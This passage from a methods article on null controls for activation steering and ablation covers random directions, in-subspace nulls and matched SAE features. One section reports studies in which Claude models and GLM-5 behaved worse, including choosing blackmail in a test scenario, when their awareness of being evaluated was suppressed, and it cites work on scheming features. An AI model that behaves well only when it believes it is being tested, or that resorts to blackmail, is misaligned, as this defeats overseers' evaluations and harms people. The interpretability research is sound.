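with F calculated at each token. Researchers should therefore measure the off-target KL of each ablation as well as the amount it removes.

Two ablations that remove the same amount can also leave different signals behind. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablations on a scale where 1 is a component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and −3 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement puts it at 0 on this scale, so it favours neither answer. If the values are instead 3 and 1, setting the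 neuron to zero still removes 3 but puts it at −2 on the scale, past its normal position of −1 for the false statement.

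## Random isotropic directions

The simplest null direction is an isotropic one, which is equally likely to point anywhere in the activation space. Drawing one takes no data, only the number of dimensions d:

1. Draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they form a vector z.
2. Divide z by its length to get v = z/‖z‖.
3. Choose the coefficient that gives v the same dose as the target.

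For example, if d is 3 and the draw z is (1, −2, 2), its length is 3 and v is (0.33, −0.67, 0.67). Under the normal distribution, the probability density of z depends only on its length, so no direction is favoured. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the default of many random-number functions, are all positive, so directions built from them cluster around one diagonal, and any two have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

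Luo and colleagues describe the isotropic family as a geometric null that "preserves nothing but scale".

### Nearly orthogonal to everything

The cosine between an isotropic direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, as in the toy model. For d = 5,120 that is 0.014. Among 1,000 draws, the largest absolute cosine with the target would typically be only about 0.05. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, which matches the formula for that model's 2,560 dimensions. Retained alignment is therefore negligible. At d = 5,120, subtracting a typical draw's component along the target shortens the draw by only about 0.01%.

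Because isotropic draws are nearly orthogonal to the target, they will also practically never be as close to it as related directions can be. The abstention study built directions for three reasons to decline a question: it is ambiguous, it asks about something the model doesn't know, or it is harmful. The most effective directions for the three had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 with each other, which is 5 to 10 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 2,560 dimensions.

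The variance of the activations along a draw is predictable too, because it is close to the average over all dimensions. Suppose the average variance over 5,120 dimensions is 1, but 100 of them carry 90% of the total. The variance is then 46 along each of those 100 and about 0.1 along each of the others. Along an isotropic draw, it is 1, give or take about 13%, which is a small fraction of the variance along any direction the model uses heavily.

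A common objection is that isotropic directions are a weak baseline, because the covariance of activations is very uneven. Some evidence from SAEs supports this. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving them the same distance in a random isotropic direction, which had made SAE errors look abnormally harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reproduced this result, but the gap generally shrank when the random directions had a more realistic covariance. The gap nearly vanished at layer 6, although results varied considerably between layers.

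### What a pass rules out

If a target direction has a larger effect than many isotropic random directions of equal norm, an arbitrary push of that size would not usually produce the same effect. If doses are matched by off-target KL instead, the same conclusion applies to arbitrary pushes that disturb unrelated predictions equally. Neither result shows that the target's own feature causes the effect, because the random directions barely overlap with any other feature and so don't test whether one would produce the same effect.

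In the abstention study, random vectors produced no clear systematic change in how often the model declined, but directions for the wrong kind of abstention did. Without steering, for example, Qwen3-4B was unsure when asked who played a made-up character in a film. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress. That direction came from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones and had no obvious connection to films.

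Gao and colleagues provide another example with their CAA vectors for questions about social norms. They drew five Gaussian vectors, scaled them to the CAA vector's length, and subtracted their effect from the CAA vector's. With the original answer letters, the remaining effect averaged 4.94 on their standardised scale and varied little across the five random vectors (4.84 to 5.06). With the letters reversed, it averaged zero. Testing only the original letters would have shown a large margin over random directions and no sign that the letters mattered.

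### Random does not mean neutral

Random isotropic directions often have very little effect. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations within a random plane instead of one built from refusal directions, and this had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. However, whether a test detects an effect depends on how sensitive its measurements are.

The abstention study ran its random-vector test once, against three runs for the main tests. A rate measured on 128 questions has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, so a single run could easily miss a five-point shift at any one layer. But the researchers tested every layer at several strengths, and a consistent shift across those would probably have shown up. The test could not have detected an increase in refusals of harmful requests, because the model already refused all of them without steering.

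*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* found that its random direction lowered the share of social events, and measured that effect more carefully on 100 stories at each of six strengths. The table gives differences in the share in percentage points. Strength is a multiple of the activations' usual standard deviation along the target direction.

| Strength | Random direction vs no steering | Target vs no steering | Target vs random direction |
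|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −1.9 | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| 4 | −2.8 | +5.9 | +8.6 |
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +6.7 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | +33.9 |

The random direction's effect grew with strength, and at the two highest strengths its 95% confidence interval excluded zero (−11.2 to −1.9 at strength 16). Broken text doesn't explain the effect, because every story generated with the random direction had events, none was incoherent, and only one of the 100 at strength 32 had disruptive repetition.

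A null direction that shifts the outcome itself can make the target's effect look stronger. At strength 8, the target's effect was not significant compared with no steering (p = 0.15), but it was significant compared with the random direction (p = 0.006). The second p-value is smaller because the random direction happened to reduce the share of social events. Another random direction might have raised the share, which would have made the target's effect look weaker.

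The main remedy is to draw more random directions. It also helps to run each one with both signs, which this study did only for the target. If subtracting the random direction had raised the share by about as much as adding it lowered it, the likely explanation would be that the direction happened to align slightly with whatever controls social events. If subtracting it had also lowered the share, the more likely cause would be that large pushes in general lower it, and the researcher should expect the same from other random directions.

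### Removing random directions

In ablation, the isotropic control goes back at least to the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. If removing random directions did as much damage as removing the same number of targeted ones, Elazar and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence the model used the property. Their control runs also show how much random removal BERT tolerates:

| Random directions removed | Share of BERT's 768 dimensions | Word prediction accuracy |
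|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 94% |
| 22 | 3% | 93.9% |
| 36 | 5% | 93.8% |
| 133 | 17% | 92.6% |
| 264 | 34% | 89.7% |
| 585 | 76% | 56.5% |
| 738 | 96% | 12.3% |

Removing a third of all dimensions at random lowers performance by less than five points. Removing one random direction should therefore have almost no effect, and since most refusal experiments remove only one direction, nearly any target whose removal matters at all will pass this control. The 2025 rerun of amnesic probing, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, has this problem in a milder form. One of its newer methods removed fine-grained part-of-speech information using only 45 directions, which cut accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. The targeted removal clearly did something that random removal doesn't, but removing 45 high-variance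 directions might also have passed this control, whatever they encoded.

A result can be just as hard to interpret when removing the chosen directions has about the same effect as removing random ones. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the right answer depended on exactly two features. Removing both features from one RoBERTa model changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points, and removing small numbers of random directions had no effect. By the reasoning of amnesic probing, the model used neither feature, which is hard to believe given that it was right about 80% of the time. Even removing the directions that predicted the answer itself lowered this model's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

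Rozanova and colleagues think the procedure very likely removed too little information to affect the task. They had more success with the opposite intervention, which removes every direction except those associated with a feature.

### Random concept vectors

In an older precedent, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether a concept such as stripes affects an image classifier's score for "zebra". They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score.

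Kim and colleagues noticed that using random images in place of the striped ones would also yield a direction, so they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random images and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of random concept vectors, each built from two sets of random images. These vectors come from real activations and inherit some of the activations' geometry, so they are not isotropic.

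The t-test is unreliable. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered, compared with 0% for a test that shuffled the labels of the examples, and explains that the t-test underestimates how much null scores vary. This is probably because a single meaningless direction can score far from 0.5. If the gradients for all the zebra images are similar, a step along a given random direction raises the zebra score for nearly all of them or for almost none. Its TCAV score is then close to 1 or 0, even though the average over many random directions is 0.5. Retraining 500 times with the same concept images doesn't fix this, because the resulting vectors are similar.

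### When the control is still worth running

Isotropic directions are most useful when almost any perturbation might change the outcome. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, yes or no. With a fixed cut-off for "yes", a pneumonia vector raised the F1 score of one model, MedGemma, from 0.58 to 0.87. (F1 combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct.) A vector built only from affirmative and negative phrasing did equally well, which suggests that much of the gain came from moving scores across the cut-off.

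Farina and colleagues compared each steering vector with 20 random unit vectors at the same layer and coefficient. In one model, CheXOne, all three steering vectors performed within or near the range of the random ones. This failure is convincing because the comparison favoured the steering vectors. The researchers had chosen each steering vector's layer and coefficient from 45 combinations to maximise F1, and the random vectors reused those settings.

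MedGemma's pneumonia vector beat the random vectors and shifted the model's scores in a way they didn't, but it didn't improve diagnosis once each experimental condition had its own cut-off, chosen on separate images. F1 was then 0.885 with steering and 0.891 without it.

Random isotropic directions are a more informative control at large steering coefficients than at small ones. When the response is close to linear, their effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of c‖g‖/√d, where c is the coefficient, g is the gradient of the behaviour score, and d is the dimension of the activation space. A researcher who can calculate the gradient can therefore predict the result without steering. This prediction fails at larger coefficients, so researchers have to steer with random directions to measure how much a large perturbation changes the score regardless of its direction.

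Isotropic directions make a good first test because they take little compute and are usually easy to outperform. If a target direction doesn't outperform them at a matched dose, there is little reason to run comparisons that take more compute at the same setting. Isotropic directions are rarely worth testing when the target is a single ablated direction, because removing one random direction almost never has any effect.

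## Arbitrary directions inside the activation subspace

Isotropic directions are a weak baseline partly because they point mostly into parts of the activation space where activations hardly vary. A stricter test uses directions along which activations vary, such as those that separate topics or sentence structures. Comparing the target with these in-subspace null directions shows whether it has a larger effect than an arbitrary direction of the kind the model already uses.

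### Four constructions

Researchers build in-subspace null directions from a sample of activations, which should come from the same layer and token positions as the intervention. The choice of text also matters, because activations from multiple-choice prompts may vary mostly with the topic and the answer letter, whereas activations from general text vary in many more ways.

One construction uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The researcher subtracts the average activation, finds the top k components u₁, …, uₖ, draws k independent normal numbers z₁, …, zₖ, and scales the sum

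v = z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ

to length 1. Every direction in the k-dimensional subspace is then equally likely. Luo and colleagues did this with k = 8. If the researcher forgets to subtract the average activation, the first component may be little more than that average, which is the same for every prompt.

A Gaussian draw with the activations' covariance weights all the components instead of cutting them off at k. The researcher weights each component uᵢ by zᵢ times the activations' standard deviation along uᵢ, then adds up the weighted components. The researcher can also make the draw without computing any components, by multiplying each centred activation in the sample by its own random normal number and adding up the results.

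Covariance-matched Gaussian draws favour high-variance directions, so they are a weaker null than isotropic draws for a behaviour that depends on low-variance dimensions. If the activations have variance λ along the gradient g and total variance T, the typical cosine between a draw and g is about √(λ/T). In the earlier example, 100 of the 5,120 dimensions carried 90% of the variance. The typical cosine is then about 0.095 if g lies within those 100 dimensions and 0.004 if it lies outside them, compared with 0.014 for an isotropic draw.

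A researcher can also take real activations x₁ and x₂ from two unrelated tokens and use their difference. Daniel (2024), describing the work behind *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, justifies this with the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly a constant b plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, with weights fᵢ(x). Subtracting cancels the constant:

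x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

The difference is therefore a mixture of the model's own features. Features that are stronger at the second token get negative weights, which Daniel expects to be less meaningful.

A single difference also contains features specific to its two tokens, most of which average out in a target built from hundreds of pairs. Averaging many unrelated differences removes them too, but by the central limit theorem the average approaches a Gaussian draw with the activations' covariance, so the researcher might as well use Gaussian draws directly.

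The last construction uses the same method as the target vector but applies it to an unrelated concept or task. These vectors resemble the target most closely, since they come from the same number of examples and the same averaging, and each represents a concept or task. But the researcher has to judge what counts as unrelated, and only a limited number of concepts have suitable examples. It helps to choose all the concepts before steering with any of them.

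Studies that steer many behaviours already have vectors they can use as null directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for example, built a vector for each of its behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts. If a study measures every vector's effect on every behaviour, it can judge how unusual the effect of a behaviour's own vector is by comparing it with the other vectors' effects on that behaviour. A random direction would have been a much weaker comparison. In a small check with one random seed, it moved the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient.

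### Choosing k

The null directions resemble the target when k is small and isotropic directions when k is large. The table shows the expected retained alignment if the target lies entirely inside the subspace.

| k | Standard deviation of the cosine with the target | Absolute cosine that one draw in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

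In a subspace with k = 8 dimensions, one random direction in 20 has at least 44% of its squared length along the target. Using such a direction as a null partly tests the target itself, or its opposite if the cosine between them is negative.

Two reasonable rules for choosing k can disagree badly. One rule keeps enough components to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. Another uses the participation ratio,

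(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. This equals k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none. In the example with 5,120 dimensions, the rules give 100 and 123. But suppose one component carries half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The 90% rule then gives 801 and the participation ratio gives 4.

Neither rule is right in general, because a model can be sensitive to dimensions in which its activations vary little. The researcher should choose k before seeing the results and also report results for a few other values. Steering with only the target's projection onto the subspace, without rescaling it, is another useful check. If the effect disappears, the target works through dimensions that the null directions leave out, so comparing it with those directions gives little information about how unusual the target is.

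### A better baseline for GPT-2

Daniel's experiments show how much the details of a baseline can matter. Daniel moved GPT-2 small's layer 6 activations a chosen distance in various directions, over about 2 million tokens, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

An earlier experiment by Heimersheim used random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. Its direction was r − x, from the model's current activation x towards a random activation r. Because this direction contains −x, moving along it partly erases the current activation, which adding an SAE feature doesn't usually do. Daniel used the difference between two random activations instead, and the average KL fell.

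Before the correction, moving towards real activations changed predictions more than moving towards Gaussian ones, as if real activations had important structure beyond their covariance. Once neither baseline contained −x, the two had almost the same effect. So on average, at least in this layer of this small model, Gaussian draws are about as good a null as differences between real activations.

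The new baseline largely explained why SAE errors had looked abnormally harmful, but it also weakened a result in favour of SAEs. All the SAE feature directions changed predictions more than isotropic directions did, which fits the idea that SAEs find directions the model uses. However, some SAEs' features had larger effects than covariance-matched directions, while others had smaller ones. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had larger effects, but Daniel notes that this may be because their directions are better aligned with the top principal components.

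All these comparisons used steps of equal length. Matching the steps by KL instead can remove much of the difference between isotropic and in-subspace nulls. In the toy model with 16 active dimensions, the part of an isotropic direction outside those dimensions doesn't affect the score. Suppose it doesn't affect unrelated predictions either, and the model is equally sensitive to all 16 dimensions. KL matching then raises the coefficient about 16-fold, until the part of the step inside those dimensions is as long as an in-subspace step. The target's p-value against isotropic directions rises from 10⁻⁵⁹ to 0.17, the same as against in-subspace ones.

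Real models probably respond at least slightly to most directions, and a perturbation 16 times as large may not have 16 times the effect. In-subspace directions are therefore still worth running at matched KL, but a wide gap between the two nulls at equal norm may come mostly from a difference in effective perturbation size.

### Two function vectors, two results

Shih and colleagues tested one function vector in Llama and one in Qwen. Both scored higher than a random direction, but only Llama's also scored higher than the three structured directions, which were derived from the model's activations. In Qwen, a score of 1 means a gain of 4.41 in the log-odds of the right answer against its alternative. On average, Qwen's function vector multiplied those odds by about 11, the random direction by about 2, and the structured directions by 15 to 19.

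For each model, the researchers used separate data to choose a task, layer and coefficient at which the function vector had a strong effect, then tested the vector on 64 new prompts. This selection favoured the function vectors, which makes their loss in Qwen more convincing and their win in Llama less so. In each model, the researchers tested only one random direction and one function vector for another task, too few to show how often an unrelated task's vector would do as well.

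The vectors' size makes the result harder to interpret. Qwen's function vector and the directions compared with it were 77 times as long as the natural change in activations. At that length, even a direction inside the activation subspace can push an activation far outside its normal range. Qwen may respond to very large pushes along many structured directions in a way that has little to do with tense. Comparing the directions at a natural size wouldn't settle this, because the function vectors had almost no effect at that size (0.007 and 0.017).

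Comparison directions also helped in a follow-up test on four tasks in two models. Shih and colleagues added the function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. The effect disappeared when they subtracted the vector early, though it should have persisted if the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. It persisted only after late subtractions, at depths where the comparison directions also began to change the answer. Without those directions, the persistence at later layers could have been mistaken for evidence of a task representation.

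### When unrelated vectors change behaviour

Unrelated vectors have caused problems in tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers can learn little from its results about how it will behave elsewhere. They therefore try to suppress this awareness and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

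Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using SAE features related to evaluation and vectors from contrasting sentences, such as ones that present a scenario as fictional or real. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this made the model less likely to say that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that does mention controls. One steering vector made Claude Opus 4.5 misbehave more often than it did without steering, while the other vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

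The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, led by Bloom, repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5 in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026). In the test scenario, the model could resort to blackmail. These details come from *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, so they are less certain than the other results in this section.

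The team reportedly steered at all layers at once and checked that the model could still do mathematics and call software functions. Its control vectors came from sentence pairs unrelated to evaluation, such as one describing a woman placing a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf. The vector from that pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, whereas when steered towards "top shelf" the model did not blackmail and often said that it was in a test.

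A null direction is meant to show how much behaviour changes when the claim about the target is false, so it doesn't have to be neutral. Smith's conclusion that unrelated vectors are a poor baseline because they aren't neutral therefore seems backwards. If a vector about bookshelves changes blackmail behaviour as much as a vector about evaluation does, the size of the change is poor evidence that evaluation awareness caused it. The team reportedly still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before relying on them.

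The GLM-5 result is compatible with Anthropic's smaller effects from random controls, because the models were different and "random" can mean an isotropic direction, a random SAE feature or a vector from an arbitrary sentence pair. A vector from one sentence pair also contains much more than the intended contrast, which may be why the bookshelf vector had such a large effect.

Even a vector that outperforms its controls may not change the property it is named for. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, notes that steering reduced the model's verbalized evaluation awareness but had little effect on its unverbalized awareness.

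Sometimes the comparison vector represents a rival theory. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with SAE features for scheming and for sycophancy, and the two sets raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. This similarity is evidence against a special role for scheming, but it supports a special role for sycophancy only if features unrelated to both have smaller effects.

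A vector for an opposed concept can also exaggerate the target vector's effect when used as a baseline, because it may lower the target's score through its own content. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) notes this possibility when comparing each framework's vector with a competitor's. Suppose the target vector raises a score by 0.3, an unrelated vector leaves it unchanged, and the competing vector lowers it by 0.2. The target's advantage is 0.3 over the unrelated vector but 0.5 over the competitor. The larger figure is fair for a claim that the vectors favour one framework over the other, but it overstates the target vector's own effect.

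### Removing the target's own component

In-subspace directions can overlap heavily with the target, so researchers may want to remove the overlap. For a null direction w and a target v, both of length 1, they subtract the projection and rescale the rest to length 1:

w′ = w − (w·v)v

If the arbitrary directions keep their overlap with the target direction, the comparison tests whether the target is unusual among directions in the subspace. Removing the overlap instead tests whether directions with no component along the target can do as well.

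Making the null directions perpendicular to the target direction v can let v beat them almost automatically. In a linear model, if v has a cosine of 0.75 with the gradient, no direction perpendicular to v can have a cosine above √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66, so v beats them all. In a four-dimensional subspace, however, about 7% of unaltered random directions would beat v, so it would fail an ordinary test at the 5% level. Removing the overlap with v also breaks exchangeability because it changes only the null directions, so v's rank among them no longer gives a valid p-value.

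It is usually better to keep the null directions as drawn and plot each one's effect against its cosine with the target. In a linear model, a null direction with a cosine of 0.4 should have 0.4 times the target's effect on average. The scatter around that line shows how much other directions in the subspace contribute. If the null directions with larger effects than the target all overlap with it strongly, they are weak evidence against it. If some barely overlap with it, other directions can also affect the behaviour.

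For two related vectors, researchers sometimes remove the part that the two have in common. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* did this with an "evaluator" direction and a "criterion" direction, to isolate what each contributed. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* works out the geometry for one version, in which the shared part s is the average of the two vectors and the specific part d is half their difference. If both vectors have length r and their cosine is c, then

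‖s‖² = r²(1 + c)/2 and ‖d‖² = r²(1 − c)/2

If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, the shared part has 90% of the squared length and the specific part has 10%. Scaling the specific part back to length r makes it about 3.2 times as long as it was originally, so its effect may overstate what it contributed to the original vector's effect. Subtracting the average also makes the two vectors exact opposites. Steering with one is then the same as steering against the other, so the two results don't count as separate evidence.

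### Many directions can have the same effect

A target direction that fails to beat other directions in the activation subspace may still have an effect, because many directions can produce the same effect. Shih and colleagues cite *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) for the point that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation.

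In the toy model, a direction's effect on the score depends only on its cosine with the gradient. The target's cosine is 0.25, so every other direction with that cosine has the same effect. In 16 dimensions there are infinitely many of these, and two of them can point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.875 between them. Measuring the score therefore can't show which of them the model normally uses.

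Even if other directions in the subspace have a larger effect than the target direction, the target may still have a large and reliable effect, and its feature may still be one of several that influence the behaviour. The result is evidence against the claim that the effect depends more on this direction than on others. In Qwen, for example, the function vector clearly helped the model produce past tenses, but so did a vector for another task.

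In a more controlled experiment, Shih and colleagues found two different edits with similar effects. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then looked for the part of the activations that held one bit of the current state. Editing this bit within a 16-dimensional subspace made the model continue from the edited state 80% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same size. A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples. Yet only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, and the two edits had a median cosine similarity of 0.25.

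To find out what the edit in the subspace had changed, the researchers kept the edit fixed and changed the next move. The model's answer usually changed to the one the new move required. If the edit had only pushed the model towards a particular answer, that answer should have stayed the same, so the result is good evidence that the edit had changed the state itself.

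## Matched features and other controls for ablation

Removing one random direction almost never changes a model's behaviour, so ablation needs a stricter control, such as a direction or feature that is about as active as the target but unrelated to the claimed concept. If ablating the target does more damage than ablating such controls, the damage probably isn't due only to how active the target is.

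### How to match

Matching takes four steps:

1. Choose the statistics to match. They should be properties that could produce the effect even if the claim is false. For an SAE feature, they are usually the firing rate (the share of tokens on which the feature is active) and the average strength when active. For a direction, the natural choice is the amount that ablation removes. For a subspace, it is that amount together with the rank, the number of dimensions removed.
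2. Set a tolerance before looking at any ablation results.
3. Draw several controls for each target from the same layer and, for features, from the same SAE.
4. Report how close the matches are and how many targets had none.

Features matched on average strength can still differ in ablation dose. Suppose one feature has strength 5 whenever it fires, and another fires at strengths 1 and 9 equally often. Both average 5, but at active tokens ablation removes an average squared length of 25 for the first feature and 41 for the second.

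A tolerance can also be looser than it sounds, since matching strength to within a factor of two allows a fourfold difference in squared length. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this tolerance in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They ablated SAE features that fire on a single word and its variants, and matched each one to a random control feature by average strength. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, ablating the single-word features lowered the model's score for their word significantly more than ablating the controls did. The effect also held among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so differences in strength probably don't explain it.

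The pool of candidates has to contain good matches. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated directions found by a probe, a linear classifier that reads some variable from the activations. As controls, Jiang drew 10,000 random unit vectors and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the target's. Jiang aimed for matches within 20% but widened the band when fewer than 200 vectors qualified. Most targets had tens of times the variance of a random direction. If the draws were isotropic, fewer than 20 in 10,000 would reach even ten times the average variance, so many controls probably removed much less than their targets did. Drawing candidates from the activation subspace would have given closer matches.

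Even when controls closely match the target on activity, the model may not be equally sensitive to them, so off-target KL still matters. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example they picked after their main analysis. Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Ablating the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%, although that edit was only a quarter as long.

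### Over-matching

A control can also resemble the target too closely. This over-matching happens when controls share the property the claim is about, so ablating them has the same effect for the same reason.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares two nulls for ablating blocks (components of a layer) in image classifiers. Each ablation replaces one block's output x with the average output x̄, which changes the activations by Δ = x̄ − x. The main null adds the same numbers as Δ in a shuffled order, so the change has the same length at every position but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, shuffled changes reduced accuracy about as much as real ones, to within 0.05 percentage points on average. In DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled changes,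 so the test can detect a difference when there is one.

Their other null keeps the numbers in order but flips the sign of about half of them. Suppose a coordinate has the value 5 and its average is 3. Ablation sets it to 3, a change of −2. The null either makes the same change or flips its sign, which sets the coordinate to 7. The null therefore erases about half of the block's output exactly as the real ablation does, and if the model depends on that half, the null does the same damage. Retained alignment doesn't reveal this overlap, because the flipped and unflipped coordinates cancel and the cosine between the two changes averages zero. Kousar and Zia consider this null weaker than shuffling and use it only as a check.

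Matching on the outcome would be a more obvious mistake. Guo and colleagues found that a gradient calculation predicts the sign of a feature's ablation effect 91% to 97% of the time, counting only ablations that had any effect. If a researcher chose controls with the same predicted effect on the target behaviour as the tested feature, that feature would have almost no chance of standing out.

Controls that match the target too closely make it look ordinary, so over-matching weakens the evidence from a negative result more than from a positive one. Cho and colleagues risked this in one test. Their single-word features point towards the vector that represents the word at the model's input, and the controls were equally well aligned with such vectors. Although the controls shared part of what defines the targets, ablating the targets still did significantly more damage in eight of nine settings.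 If it hadn't, it would have been unclear whether the targets were unremarkable or the controls were too similar to them.

### Testing the labels of SAE features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used matched features to test whether an SAE feature's label predicts the effect of ablating that feature. The experiment covered two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers split their text into three parts, one each for training the SAEs, labeling the features and testing the ablations. Each feature's label was its most over-represented next token, and its enrichment was how over-represented that token was. They tested the 150 most enriched features at each layer.

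For each feature, they measured how much ablation raised the prediction loss, both where the labelled token came next (ΔL_C) and everywhere else (ΔL_¬C). The score is

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.30 on the labelled token and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, then S is 2.8 and the feature passes.

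Each target feature had three controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and average activations but different labels. The researchers scored each control on the target feature's token, not the control's own. Of the 600 target features, 191 had labels too rare in the test text and 4 had no suitable control, which left 405. The last two columns of the table describe a separate check on the test.

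| Model and layer | Features tested | Enriched features that passed | Matched controls that passed | Gradient directions that passed | Gradient directions with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

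The difference between the overall pass rates, 45% and 0.5%, has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The control rate of 0.5% is low partly because it combines three controls by majority vote. With one control per feature, the rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance with a cutoff of 1.96.

The excluded features could change the pass rate more. It would have been 31% if all 191 with rare labels had failed and about 63% if all had passed. Most were excluded for an incidental reason, since 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article. The excluded features also had a median enrichment close to that of the tested features (53 against 55), so they show no obvious sign of being worse.

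The matching has a larger weakness, which follows from the definition of enrichment. By Bayes' rule,

P(token | active) / P(token) = P(active | token) / P(active)

so a feature with an enrichment of 55 is active 55 times as often as usual where its labelled token comes next. A control with the same overall firing rate and no connection to that token is active there only at its usual rate. It therefore receives about 1/55 of the target's dose at the positions that determine ΔL_C. Part of the gap between 45% and 0.5% may come from where the features are active, not from what their directions represent.

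Choosing controls that fire equally often at those positions would be over-matching, because it would equalise enrichment, the property whose value the experiment was testing. A better additional control, like Kousar and Zia's shuffled change, would subtract the same strengths at the same tokens but along a direction with its coordinates shuffled. If that also hurt the labelled token more than other tokens, the direction would matter less than where the edit happened.

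### Positive controls

An enriched feature could fail the ablation test because its label was misleading or because the test missed a real effect. To find out which, the researchers added positive controls, which are directions that should pass. For each labelled token, they ablated the direction of the gradient of its logit with respect to the activations.

In Pythia-160M, 90% of the gradient directions passed, compared with 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. This suggests the test is reasonably sensitive in that model. However, a gradient direction may have a much larger effect than a typical feature, so the test could still miss small effects.

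In Pythia-410M, the positive controls failed. At layer 8, ablating the gradient direction lowered the labelled token's score less than other tokens' scores in 93% of cases. The test could still detect effects at this layer, since 42% of the enriched features passed. A more likely explanation than an insensitive test is that a gradient measures the effect of adding a direction, while ablation removes whatever the activation already has along it. To first order, ablating a unit direction v from the activation h changes the logit by −(h·v)(v·g), where g is the gradient. If v points along g, then v·g is positive, but h·v can have either sign. When h·v is negative, ablation raises the token's score. Gradient directions therefore make better positive controls for steering than for ablation.

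The researchers set their main measure and matching rule before an earlier run, in which 46% of features and 7% of controls passed. They then changed the labels, the ablation, the standard error and the matching, among other things. The controls' pass rate fell, but because they made so many changes at once, it isn't clear how much of the fall came from better matching.

### When ablating the target does nothing

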